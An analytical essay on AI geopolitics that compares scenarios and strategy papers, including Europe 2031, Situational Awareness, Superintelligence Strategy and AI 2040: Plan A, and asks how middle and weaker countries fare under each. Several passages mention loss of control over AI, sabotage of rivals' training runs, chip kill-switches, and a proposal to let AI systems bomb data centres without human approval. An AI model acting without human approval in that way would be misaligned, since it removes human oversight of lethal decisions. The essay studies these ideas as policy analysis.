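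By June 2030 Germany's largest carmaker is nearly bankrupt and worth €18 billion. Atlas, worth $13 trillion, tries to buy it so that it can make robots in the carmaker's factories. Berlin blocks the sale on national security grounds, and within 72 hours the White House announces huge tariffs on European cars. Three weeks later the sale goes ahead, presented as a partnership in which the German state holds 20 per cent. Ten more deals like it follow. Rising welfare costs and shrinking tax revenue push France, Italy, Spain and Greece into a debt crisis, and Chinese state lenders offer southern Europe terms that no European institution can match.

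China's courtship alarms Washington, which decides in March 2031 that it must control ASML directly. It proposes a joint Dutch-American holding company in which the US has the controlling vote on exports, customers and technology transfers. It also offers large investments, though in factories on American soil, and a share of AI profits for every European citizen, starting at perhaps €100 a year. If Europe refuses, all of Europe drops to the third tier and loses American AI completely. Beijing threatens to cut exports of rare metals and robots if the Dutch sign. Europe must choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China, and isolation, which would now anger both powers. The German and Polish leaders want the American deal, the Spanish leader prefers China and the French president would reject both. The chapter ends before they decide.

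ASML does not save Europe in this scenario because the US, through its Taiwanese partners, has gathered enough EUV machines and maintenance knowledge to manage without the company for longer than Europe can manage without AI. If the US had a smaller stockpile, Europe could threaten the US instead, although Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* gives other reasons why Europe could not freely use the company as leverage.

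European countries also fare differently from one another in the story. In 2029 the Netherlands has protection and access without a vote, while Germany and France get rationed access. Britain, outside the EU, finds it easier to make its own arrangements with Washington and handles the transition much better than most of its neighbours.

### Where the numbers come from

The scenario's best-known figure is that in mid-2026 Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the US has 80 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* bases the European figures on a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, if companies build most of what they have announced. A few very large projects account for much of that growth, as AI World notes in its review of 101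 European sites.

Juijn and colleagues put the world total at about 370 GW by 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. They started from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 435 GW by 2030 and lowered it, mainly because ASML can make only a limited number of machines. If European policy stays as it is, Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028 and falls back to a little over 5 per cent by 2031. The US then has just under 70 per cent, China about 15 per cent and everyone else about 11 per cent.

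In the story's figures, the US has 12.4 times as much AI computing power as Europe in January 2025 and 12.3 times as much in March 2031. The gap is narrowest in November 2028, at nine times, only a few months before the US starts rationing. Europe's decline therefore comes from the growing value of computing power and from Washington's willingness to exploit its lead, rather than from a shrinking share.

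Consultants expect data centres to grow more slowly than in *Europe 2031*. Schaubroeck (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, gives McKinsey's central estimate of about 220 GW for all the world's data centres by 2030. AI takes some 70 per cent of that, or about 154 GW, roughly half the 300 GW implied by the scenario's growth rates for the end of that year. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) is lower still, with nearly 350 GW for all purposes by 2035 and just under 60 per cent of it for AI. McKinsey's estimate is harder to reconcile with the scenario because it is a forecast of demand. In the scenario, the US rations AI in 2029 because customers want much more than data centres can supply. With half the demand, there might be no shortage.

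### Leverage as the remedy

Europe 2031's summary makes five recommendations. Three concern bargaining power, and call for Europe to invest heavily in data centres, energy and semiconductors, to form a small coalition of middle powers, and to build on its strength in robotics and industrial AI, where its factories have data and know-how that others need. The other two are to adopt a Danish-style labour market, in which firms can dismiss workers more easily but the state supports and retrains them, and to win over voters with a positive vision of AI.

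The plan's target is 15 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, or about 55 GW. Europe cannot pay for this alone, so the plan relies on the large American cloud companies. Caroline argues in the epilogue that these companies have plenty of money but are short of time, and that opening a data centre a month earlier is worth billions to them. Europe could attract them by creating special zones and cutting the wait for permits from two years to three months. In return, it would ask for guaranteed access to frontier models and keep the sites under European law.

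Caroline thinks 15 per cent would serve most European customers, and that the risk of losing so much capacity would have deterred Washington from cutting Europe off. In the forecast, Europe's gain would come mostly from the US, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points to around 60 per cent. If American companies ran every European site, they would have roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power across the US and Europe, and European governments could seize about a fifth of that. Losing it would hurt the US in a close race with China, but carrying out the threat would hurt Europe too, because a government that seized the sites would still need somebody to supply the models.

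The coalition would bring the Netherlands, Germany and France together with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something that the AI industry needs, and together they could demand access or safer models, or mediate between the US and China. Two events in the plot cast doubt on this. Japan and South Korea abandon the Dutch in 2028 because they need American troops. A year later the US splits the proposed coalition by putting the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in its top tier and leaving out France and Germany. An alliance formed in 2026 might have held, but only if its members had promised one another something worth more than a place in the top tier.

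### Is it a bet?

The most detailed criticism comes from Frederike Kaltheuner, who shares the frustration with EU policy expressed in *Europe 2031*. She objects that *Europe 2031* shows what Europe would lose by ignoring AI if the forecast is right, but leaves out what it would lose by following the advice if the forecast is wrong. The forecast assumes that AI will spread through society within years, that the leaders' advantage will last, and that the best models will be worth far more to their users than slightly older ones. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and a lasting advantage would break the present trend. Kaltheuner cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds that the gap between frontier models and their followers has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months.

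A story that depends on a chain of premises is less likely to come true than it feels to a reader. If five independent premises each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The premises in *Europe 2031* are not fully independent, though. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the lead would probably last longer and be worth more, so several premises could come true together. Kaltheuner's argument shows that this future is far from certain, but a one-in-three risk would still justify substantial precautions. The choice of precautions would then depend on what they cost and whether they would work.

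She calculates that 55 GW running continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. Announced projects would already bring Europe to 21 GW, so the plan would add about 34 GW, or some 300 terawatt-hours a year. That is still enormous for a continent with crowded grids and high energy prices. To attract the companies, governments would probably have to offer tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed power. Europe would have to do less if the consultants are right about demand. Fifteen per cent of McKinsey's 154 GW is only 23 GW, close to what companies have already announced for 2031, though they might cancel some of those projects in a slower market.

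Juijn concedes part of this in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). He would prefer every data centre to have European owners and run on sustainable power, but he considers that no longer feasible. He sees the American companies as an interim solution while Europe develops its own cloud industry.

Kaltheuner's doubts about the payout are harder to answer because they come from the plot. In 2029 the US halves Europe's supply as a routine decision during a shortage, and she sees no reason why a written guarantee would prevent that. She adds that coalition members would be competing with one another for the same chips, capital and energy. One possible reply is that the guarantee depends more on the hostage value of the data centres than on the text of an agreement. But the story never tests this, and the missing branch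 would have helped to do so.

She also objects to the ban on open-weight models, on which the story's ending depends. China would have to give up its most effective way of spreading its technology abroad, and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. The story partly answers this by saying that no European firm with a compliance department will use the Chinese alternatives by 2029, but that seems a weak deterrent for companies facing ruin.

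Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies foreign policy, raises a different worry in *Europe 2031: A Response* (Effective Altruism Forum, July 2026). She asks whether a European building boom would speed up the development of dangerous AI and strengthen the American companies that already dominate it. The scenario's forecast addresses the first concern. Factories already make AI chips at close to full capacity, so a European data centre mostly takes chips that would have gone elsewhere. *Europe 2031* accepts that faster permits might bring some sites into use sooner. It says less about the second concern, since the leading companies would remain American wherever their chips were.

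One defender replied to Weiler that a story is a fire alarm, not a fire-safety report, and is supposed to make people act. The defender also argued that Europe can do nothing about concentrated power until it has some of its own. Weiler largely accepts the point about stories but thinks that acting in an ill-considered direction is worse than not acting. Kaltheuner reports that the story has already changed policy discussions, and that within weeks the talk in closed meetings shifted from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could secure frontier models, whatever it took.

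### Non-alignment as a strength

A commenter on Weiler's post, pmanen, questions whether Europe is as weak as the story makes it. The commenter argues that middle powers often do well when two great powers compete, that Europe gets on better with the US and with China than they do with each other, and that its large, rich market should appeal to AI companies that need steady revenue. Yet ASML, which both rivals depend on, appears in the last act as a liability. pmanen thinks this comes from treating AI as a race with a single finishing line, in which a country's market and industry matter only if they improve its position. The commenter also finds it odd that a story about the horrors of dependence recommends more American chips, models and cloud services in Europe.

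Juijn gives the best reply to the argument about markets, although he was discussing the EU's AI Act. European rules work because American companies do not want to lose European customers, but if computing power is scarce, those companies can sell all they have at home. In the scenario, this happens in April 2029, when losing European business has no noticeable effect on the companies' profits. A big market therefore gives Europe leverage mainly when AI companies are short of customers rather than chips.

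The plot partly supports pmanen. In 2028, when no other power is competing with Washington for Europe's support, Europe gives up ASML's exports to China and gets nothing in return. By 2031 China is offering loans and market access, and Washington is offering investment and cash for every citizen. The terms are poor, but they are the first Europe has received. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Washington also improves its offer to allies once a rival supplier of AI appears. In *Europe 2031* the competition comes too late, after debt has divided the European governments and the US has built up its stock of machines.

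### "White Flag Festival"

In 2025, the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank for international relations, had already imagined an American ultimatum in "White Flag Festival". It is part of Plausible Tomorrows, a set of short futures, each with an analysis of what it would mean for Dutch security. In the scenario, only the US and China have highly advanced AI, and open models are easy to get but much worse.

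At the start of the scenario, in late 2025, President Trump tells the EU to choose between Chinese and American technology. It will lose American AI if it keeps using Chinese products. It must also drop most of its ethical rules for AI and buy fewer Chinese goods. The EU already depends too heavily on American technology to refuse. American systems then take over office work across Europe, and money flows to Silicon Valley until the digital deficit becomes a trade deficit for the whole economy. The same happens to Canada and Japan. When European politicians propose taxing AI products to recover some of the money, Trump threatens to pull the US out of NATO.

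In one scenario, an update that lets humanoid robots look after children overloads the electricity grid on 4 July 2029, and the Netherlands loses power for days. A man called Sytse has to relearn how to plan a route and form an opinion, and finds he enjoys it. Neighbours barter, and some wonder whether the data centres should stay off.

Siding with China would have been worse. Russia relies on Chinese AI and robots. Beijing, unhappy with the Russian economy, uses software updates to take control of the country's automated industries. When some regions resist, their power grids and logistics stop working until they obey. Clingendael calls this "digital vassalage". *Europe 2031* never shows what alignment with China would be like, so Russia is a useful comparison.

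Europe depends on American AI in both stories, but in *Europe 2031* it suffers because it cannot get enough, while in Clingendael's "White Flag Festival" AI is plentiful and the harm comes from using it for everything. The stories also differ on what the US wants from Europe. In "White Flag Festival", Trump wants a market free of Chinese competitors and awkward rules, so the EU has something to withhold in 2025, though it is too frightened to try. By 2029 in *Europe 2031*, the American AI companies hardly need the European market, and ASML is the only thing left to take. ASML doesn't help in "White Flag Festival" either, because it is about to leave the Netherlands under foreign pressure.

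The advice differs too. Clingendael's *From foresight to execution* urges strong opposition to calls for a pause in applying the AI Act, but warns that Europe cannot rely on regulation alone. The institute's analysis of "White Flag Festival" calls for urgent investment in AI infrastructure, education and manufacturing, and the story leaves open whether European AI would have been the better choice. Juijn thinks Europe should assume it has already lost the contest to build the leading language models.

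Clingendael's *Plausible tomorrow 2* suggests how much this disagreement matters. In that scenario, the Netherlands has its own closed models, which are second-tier but competitive. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes a hostile bid for a Dutch radar start-up with military uses, the government panics and blocks the deal. In *Europe 2031*, the German government tries to do the same but reverses its decision within a month.

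## Strategy essays that offer allies a share

In *Europe 2031*, the Netherlands gives up ASML's exports to China and gets nothing in return. Several American writers have proposed a better bargain, in which countries receive lasting benefits for helping the US win the race or agreeing to stay out of it. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, outlined one in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*. That October, Dario Amodei proposed a similar bargain, built around a coalition of democracies, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued against trying to win the race and expected the great powers to hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

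The table sets out what each plan would mean for other countries.

| Plan | Who decides | What other countries get | What they give | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: close allies | The US government, perhaps with a veto for partners | A part in the American project | Talent, chips and industry | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner: everyone else | The US and its partners | Peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise of non-aggression | Their own superintelligence projects | American military power |
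| Amodei: countries outside the coalition | A coalition of democracies | The benefits of powerful AI | Support for promoting democracy | Military superiority and control of chips |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any power able to sabotage a rival | Protection from a single dominant state | Controls on chips and dangerous models | The threat of sabotage |

### A project for the closest allies

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to have an AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing does, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He calls this a prediction, but what he says about the size of the allied coalition is a recommendation, since he treats that as an open question.

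Aschenbrenner argues for winning on military grounds. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people in the war while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He is writing about China, but an ally without superintelligence, such as Japan, would be just as far behind.

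Close allies would therefore join the project. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other core democracies would bring a broader industrial base. Aschenbrenner hopes their presence would also provide checks and balances on how the US uses superintelligence. He does not name Taiwan as a member, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

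Some of these contributions would give allies less bargaining power than they seem to. DeepMind belongs to Google, so Britain would be offering a laboratory that an American company already owns. Japanese chip materials and German factories are valuable while the data centres are still under construction. But Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply after superintelligence arrives, with economic growth perhaps in the tens of per cent a year, and the project would then need its allies' industry much less. He also wants the new computing clusters to be in the United States. An ally would do best to settle its rights before handing over its contribution.

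### What the Quebec Agreement gave Britain

Aschenbrenner's model for the inner circle is the Quebec Agreement, which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed in secret in August 1943. Britain and the US pooled their work on the atomic bomb. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the work. If Washington offered the same terms for superintelligence, Britain or Japan would have a real share in decisions because they could veto an attack.

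Britain had earned its place by being early. Its government concluded in 1941 that a bomb was coming, while the American committee ignored the British report for months. But the American project grew so fast that by July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the responsible minister, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a dwindling asset. Under the agreement a year later, Britain had to let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

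Britain's veto turned out to be weak. In July 1945 British representatives consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, but this was little more than a formality. In 1946 Congress, unaware of the Quebec Agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with every other country, including Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. It tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close cooperation only in 1958, the year after it tested a hydrogen bomb.

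Britain could recover because it still had its own scientists and laboratories. Aschenbrenner wants to pool the West's best scientists and use every AI chip he can find, so an ally that later lost its place would find it much harder to start again. It would also have less time than Britain, which waited twelve years for full cooperation to resume. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead in superintelligence could mean complete dominance.

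Aschenbrenner's plan would avoid one weakness of the original. He points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. This time he wants Congress involved, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Congress would be less likely to break an agreement that the Senate had ratified than one it did not know about.

Security is harder to reconcile with a coalition. Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Aschenbrenner considers Chinese espionage one of the main reasons for a government project, and wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers. American officials could readily cite the risk of spying as a reason to keep foreigners out.

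### Peaceful benefits for everyone else

The US would offer a different deal to a broader group of countries, including non-democracies. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy and accept limits on applications that also have military uses.

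Aschenbrenner compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme that Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The US helped other countries build research reactors and train nuclear scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checked that nuclear materials stayed in civilian use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

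Civilian help can have military results. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A government that remembered this would be careful about which AI it shared, since a model that helps design medicines may also help design pathogens. Aschenbrenner expects the companies in the project to turn to civilian uses only after the initial danger has passed, as Boeing built bombers before it used the technology in its 707 airliner. He also expects open-weight models to lag a couple of years behind the best. Countries outside the project would get useful AI, but by his reasoning a delay that long could decide a war.

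The deal is also much easier to enforce against the recipients than against the US. American military power would back the ban on rival projects, as Aschenbrenner says it ultimately did for nuclear weapons, but he proposes nothing that would hold the US to its promise of non-aggression. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, and countries that gave up their AI projects would have little means of pressing the US to keep its word. The inner circle might give them some protection if its members had a veto and were willing to use it for a country such as Indonesia.

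Once it was clear that the US would win, Aschenbrenner would have the US offer China and other adversaries similar terms, including a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. A neutral country that signed early would therefore get little more than China could get by holding out, apart from an earlier start.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls his version an "entente", a term from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries. The remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain. He too compares his plan loosely to Atoms for Peace.

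Amodei doesn't say which countries would join the coalition or how they would vote, so it is unclear whether a country like Belgium would help set the terms or just sign them. The plan also requires close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, which would give companies like his own a large role.

In return for the benefits, countries would have to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. This would be easy for Norway, but Vietnam and Saudi Arabia would be backing a campaign against their own systems of government. Amodei hopes that AI will give dissidents tools that dictators cannot block. An autocrat with a choice would surely prefer Aschenbrenner's offer, under which the US would guarantee not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs.

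### What poorer countries might gain

Amodei is much more specific than Aschenbrenner about the benefits. He thinks perhaps half of powerful AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival. AI could improve the planning of disease eradication campaigns, and scientists could develop a single-dose malaria vaccine or alter the mosquitoes that carry the disease. He also hopes for higher crop yields and cheaper ways to limit climate change.

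His "dream scenario" for the economy is growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Starting from the $2,000 per head he gives for the region, it would take the full ten. Income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's roughly $13,000. Population growth would make it take longer.

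Half of that growth would come from the spread of new technology and half from better economic decisions, which "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help governments make. Amodei recognises that some governments will be sceptical, and wants to respect their right to decide. But if the AI ran in the coalition's data centres, a poor country that followed this plan would depend on foreign suppliers for its economic policy as well as its medicines. Amodei worries that automation could make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to become rich.

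Amodei would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. Yet his proposed entente would offer countries benefits in exchange for political support. He does not specify what the coalition would withhold from a country that refused, so a government struggling with malaria could not tell whether a vaccine would depend on its support.

### Limits on what democracies may do

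Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) turns from the benefits of AI to its risks, including the risks of democracies using it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he still thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He identifies four tools autocracies could use for oppression: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from AI.

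The Decoder reports that he still favours using AI against autocracies "from the inside". He finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making by AI more complicated, mainly because they could leave too few "fingers on the button".

Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on American power, and he warns that a dictator with robotic forces would no longer have to fear a coup. Allies have good reason to share his concern, because an American president with such forces would also face fewer checks, and allies have no vote in American elections. A requirement for allied consent, like the one in the Quebec Agreement, would give allied governments a say in whether those forces are used.

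Amodei's rule gives allies limited protection. It would presumably stop the US from directing personalised propaganda at Danes, but probably not from cutting off Denmark's access to AI in a trade dispute, because democracies have always used economic pressure.

### What deterrence does for weaker states

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a strategy with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject an American project to win the race, arguing that satellites could easily spot it, rivals could attack it, and China would not wait quietly for the US to dictate terms. They cite *Situational Awareness* as an example of "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly".

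*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a form of deterrence is already emerging, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project. They would start by spying on it, and might then secretly corrupt its training runs, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and in an extreme case bomb them. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt.

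A country such as Ghana, which can neither join the race nor carry out sabotage on this scale, would benefit only as a bystander. It would be safer if the US and China stopped each other from gaining a monopoly or losing control of their AI, but it would have no say in when a project has gone too far. The great powers would judge that by the threat to themselves, and they might tolerate a system that endangered only weaker countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of superiority, "subnuclear dominance", that would let a state subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones but not overcome a nuclear arsenal. China might be able to live with an America that had such weapons because it would still have its nuclear deterrent, which Ghana lacks.

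The sabotage could also harm other countries directly, since the possible methods include tampering with chip factories, and the most advanced factories are in Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities to limit the harm from an attack, but a country that hosts them for the income still becomes a target. They also suggest inspections and joint off-switches, which would make sabotage less necessary. These could give weaker states a formal role, but the strategy does not specify who would control the switches.

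The nonproliferation part of the strategy aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could report their location, require regular authorisation and shut down after crossing a border. Weak states have a strong interest in preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism, because a pandemic would do great damage in countries with few hospitals. In return for that protection, they would have to accept that a foreign authority could switch off chips they had paid for.

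Small countries might face extra suspicion. Signal delays can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider enough to tell whether it is in the right country. But this is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from southern Malaysia, so countries like these would probably have to accept more inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree to ban the open release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would make everyone safer, but it would take away a kind of advanced AI that no foreign government can withdraw. They would still let states they consider "responsible" have models with weapons potential, but they do not define "responsible."

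The advice on competitiveness offers weaker states the least. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, and they urge governments to subsidise chip factories at home, which few countries could afford. If the US succeeded in making its own chips, Taiwan would lose much of its importance to the American economy, and perhaps some of its claim to American protection. They also want to make it easier for foreign AI scientists to settle in the US, which could draw talent away from countries that have little to spare.

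"Superintelligence Strategy" discusses sharing the benefits of AI only in its conclusion. It envisions a slow path to superintelligence, with multilateral supervision and "negotiated benefit-sharing", after AI has made countries richer and relations between the great powers have improved. It does not specify who would take part in the negotiations.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments could distribute wealth and later withhold it. They therefore suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. They do not extend the idea to states, but a weak state such as Ghana could ask for a similar key, which would give it something to bargain with.

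### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman present the main objection to racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is that the race is self-defeating. The objection applies to a coalition as much as to a single country. They start from the beliefs that make a race attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this. A rival that expects to lose everything then has reason to attack. Competitors in a close race also cut corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely. Even if the leader wins and keeps control, the people in charge of its AI may be powerful enough to undermine democracy at home.

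They see the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will. Reliable ways to check on each other's projects could remove that fear.

A rough calculation suggests that allies should be even more reluctant to race than the leader. Suppose the US values a safe victory at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and catastrophe at zero. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a safe victory is above 60 per cent. An ally might value restraint just as highly but an American victory at only 70, because it would receive a smaller share of the gains. It should want a chance of at least 86 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any ally that would suffer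 the whole catastrophe and receive only part of the gains.

Aschenbrenner argues that mutual restraint is not available. Cold War arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a secret crash programme might produce a decisive lead within months, and Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China fanciful while the race is close. If the alternative to racing is a Chinese victory, which the ally values at 10, racing becomes worthwhile at odds of one in seven. The argument therefore depends largely on whether each government would hold back if it could check that the other was doing the same.

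*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing what will happen. It argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous contest he predicts. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that the world failed to deal with existential threats in the twentieth century because governments put defending the nation ahead of defending humanity.

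Aschenbrenner also thinks a coalition would make the race safer, because allied talent and chips would help lengthen the US lead. With a two-year lead, the US could take six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe, which would be too risky with a lead of only two months. Amodei also wants democracies to have a clear advantage, so that they can set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

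A longer lead gives a rival more reason to strike before it is too late. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and he hopes his offer to China would prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would make that offer only when an American victory was clear, when China would have the most to fear and the least reason to trust an unenforceable promise. Bringing Japan and South Korea into the project would not reassure China, and it would make their chip suppliers targets for sabotage.

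## Plans for a US–China agreement and the place they give other countries

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If so, the US and China could both hold back once each could verify that the other was doing the same. Two plans describe what this would require. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal that delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. A draft treaty from November 2025 would halt work on superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Both plans would bind every other country but leave the main decisions to the US and China.

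### Chips first

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The premise is that the US makes only good choices while everyone else behaves realistically. The US offers China joint control over AI chips. The two governments decide who may buy new chips, trace the existing ones (they could find 98.5 per cent, by the project's estimate) and move them all to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies still train models there, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as good as the most brilliant humans, and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

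The deal would immediately affect some other countries because they have chip factories. Alexander describes these places as "client states kept on very short leashes". The US and China would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. This would presumably put Chinese inspectors inside TSMC's factories, the most valuable in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Alexander calls this step easy and doesn't mention anything Taiwan might ask for in return.

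### Observers with a share of the wealth

Later the two powers admit all other countries as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander thinks this isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, and describes it as "a nice gesture". He speaks only for himself and is not one of the scenario's credited authors.

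The authors seem to attach more importance to including other countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. These countries are best placed to undermine the deal, so admitting them is a precaution as well as a courtesy. Replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one author also defended the plan by arguing that more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, which makes power harder to abuse.

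According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, countries other than the US and China hold 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the scenario's deal and 45 per cent in 2040. The American share falls from 80 to 35 per cent, and China's rises from 8 to 20. The world total grows roughly ten-thousandfold, so the other countries end up with nearly 40,000 times as much as they had.

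The scenario is less clear about how much influence other countries would have over the rules. Countries ban a training practice everywhere once a majority of nations "(weighted by bargaining clout)" thinks it unsafe. If clout were proportional to computing power, the US could outvote all other countries combined when the deal began. By 2040 it would need the support of either China or countries with about a third of the computing power outside the US and China. Together, the US and China could still outvote the rest.

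But in the dispute that the critique quotes from the scenario, the US and China reach a decision without a vote. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. All AI research is public under the deal, so experts in Seoul or Paris could have warned about the method, but their governments take no part in the call.

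The critic doubts that governments would sign a deal with no procedure for settling such disputes, or that either power would let third countries break a tie. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to let nations work things out case by case. Most countries would therefore have access but no vote, though they might gain some influence later if their computing power grew as planned.

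The promised share of the wealth is just as vague. In the project's economic model, world output and the average person's real wealth grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, although an average can rise that much while some countries get very little. Each American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, but Alexander gives no figure for people in other countries.

Even a country that became rich could fall dangerously far behind. Alexander points out that if the US grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. By the same arithmetic, it would grow about 165-fold relative to that of a country growing at 50 per cent. To prevent a new arms race, all the countries in the deal confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones. All of them monitor the zones, so the observers can watch the two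 powers as well as being watched.

### Hostages in Mongolia and Canada

The plan also gives each power a way to stop the other from cheating, called mutually assured compute destruction. In Forethought's description, the US builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending encrypted messages. If one side cheated, the other could wreck the cheater's AI without attacking its homeland, which might prevent a wider war.

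Mongolia and Canada would attract enormous investment and become the designated battlefield. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of responses to the scenario, Kyle Corbitt cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada as a soft target for the US, but the reviewer thinks the host countries would agree if the deal made economic sense.

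Payment would not give the host countries a say in whether to strike the data centres on their territory. Forethought worries that leaders would hesitate to destroy so much wealth, so it suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. A host government such as Canada's would then have no human decision-maker to appeal to. Forethought also suggests that the US keep its forces well away from the country that hosts its data centres, so that it can't defend them. Mongolia, which borders only Russia and China, would have to give up any hope of American protection.

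Hosting would also provide less leverage than *Europe 2031* envisions Europe gaining from American data centres on its soil. A host government could cut off the electricity, but it couldn't run the chips itself without the rival's messages.

Countries that hosted none of the data centres could also lose heavily. Everyone keeps some chips in cold storage, in the same proportions as before the deal. If the deal broke down and all the active data centres were destroyed, the countries outside the two powers would go from having more computing power than the US to having about 15 per cent as much.

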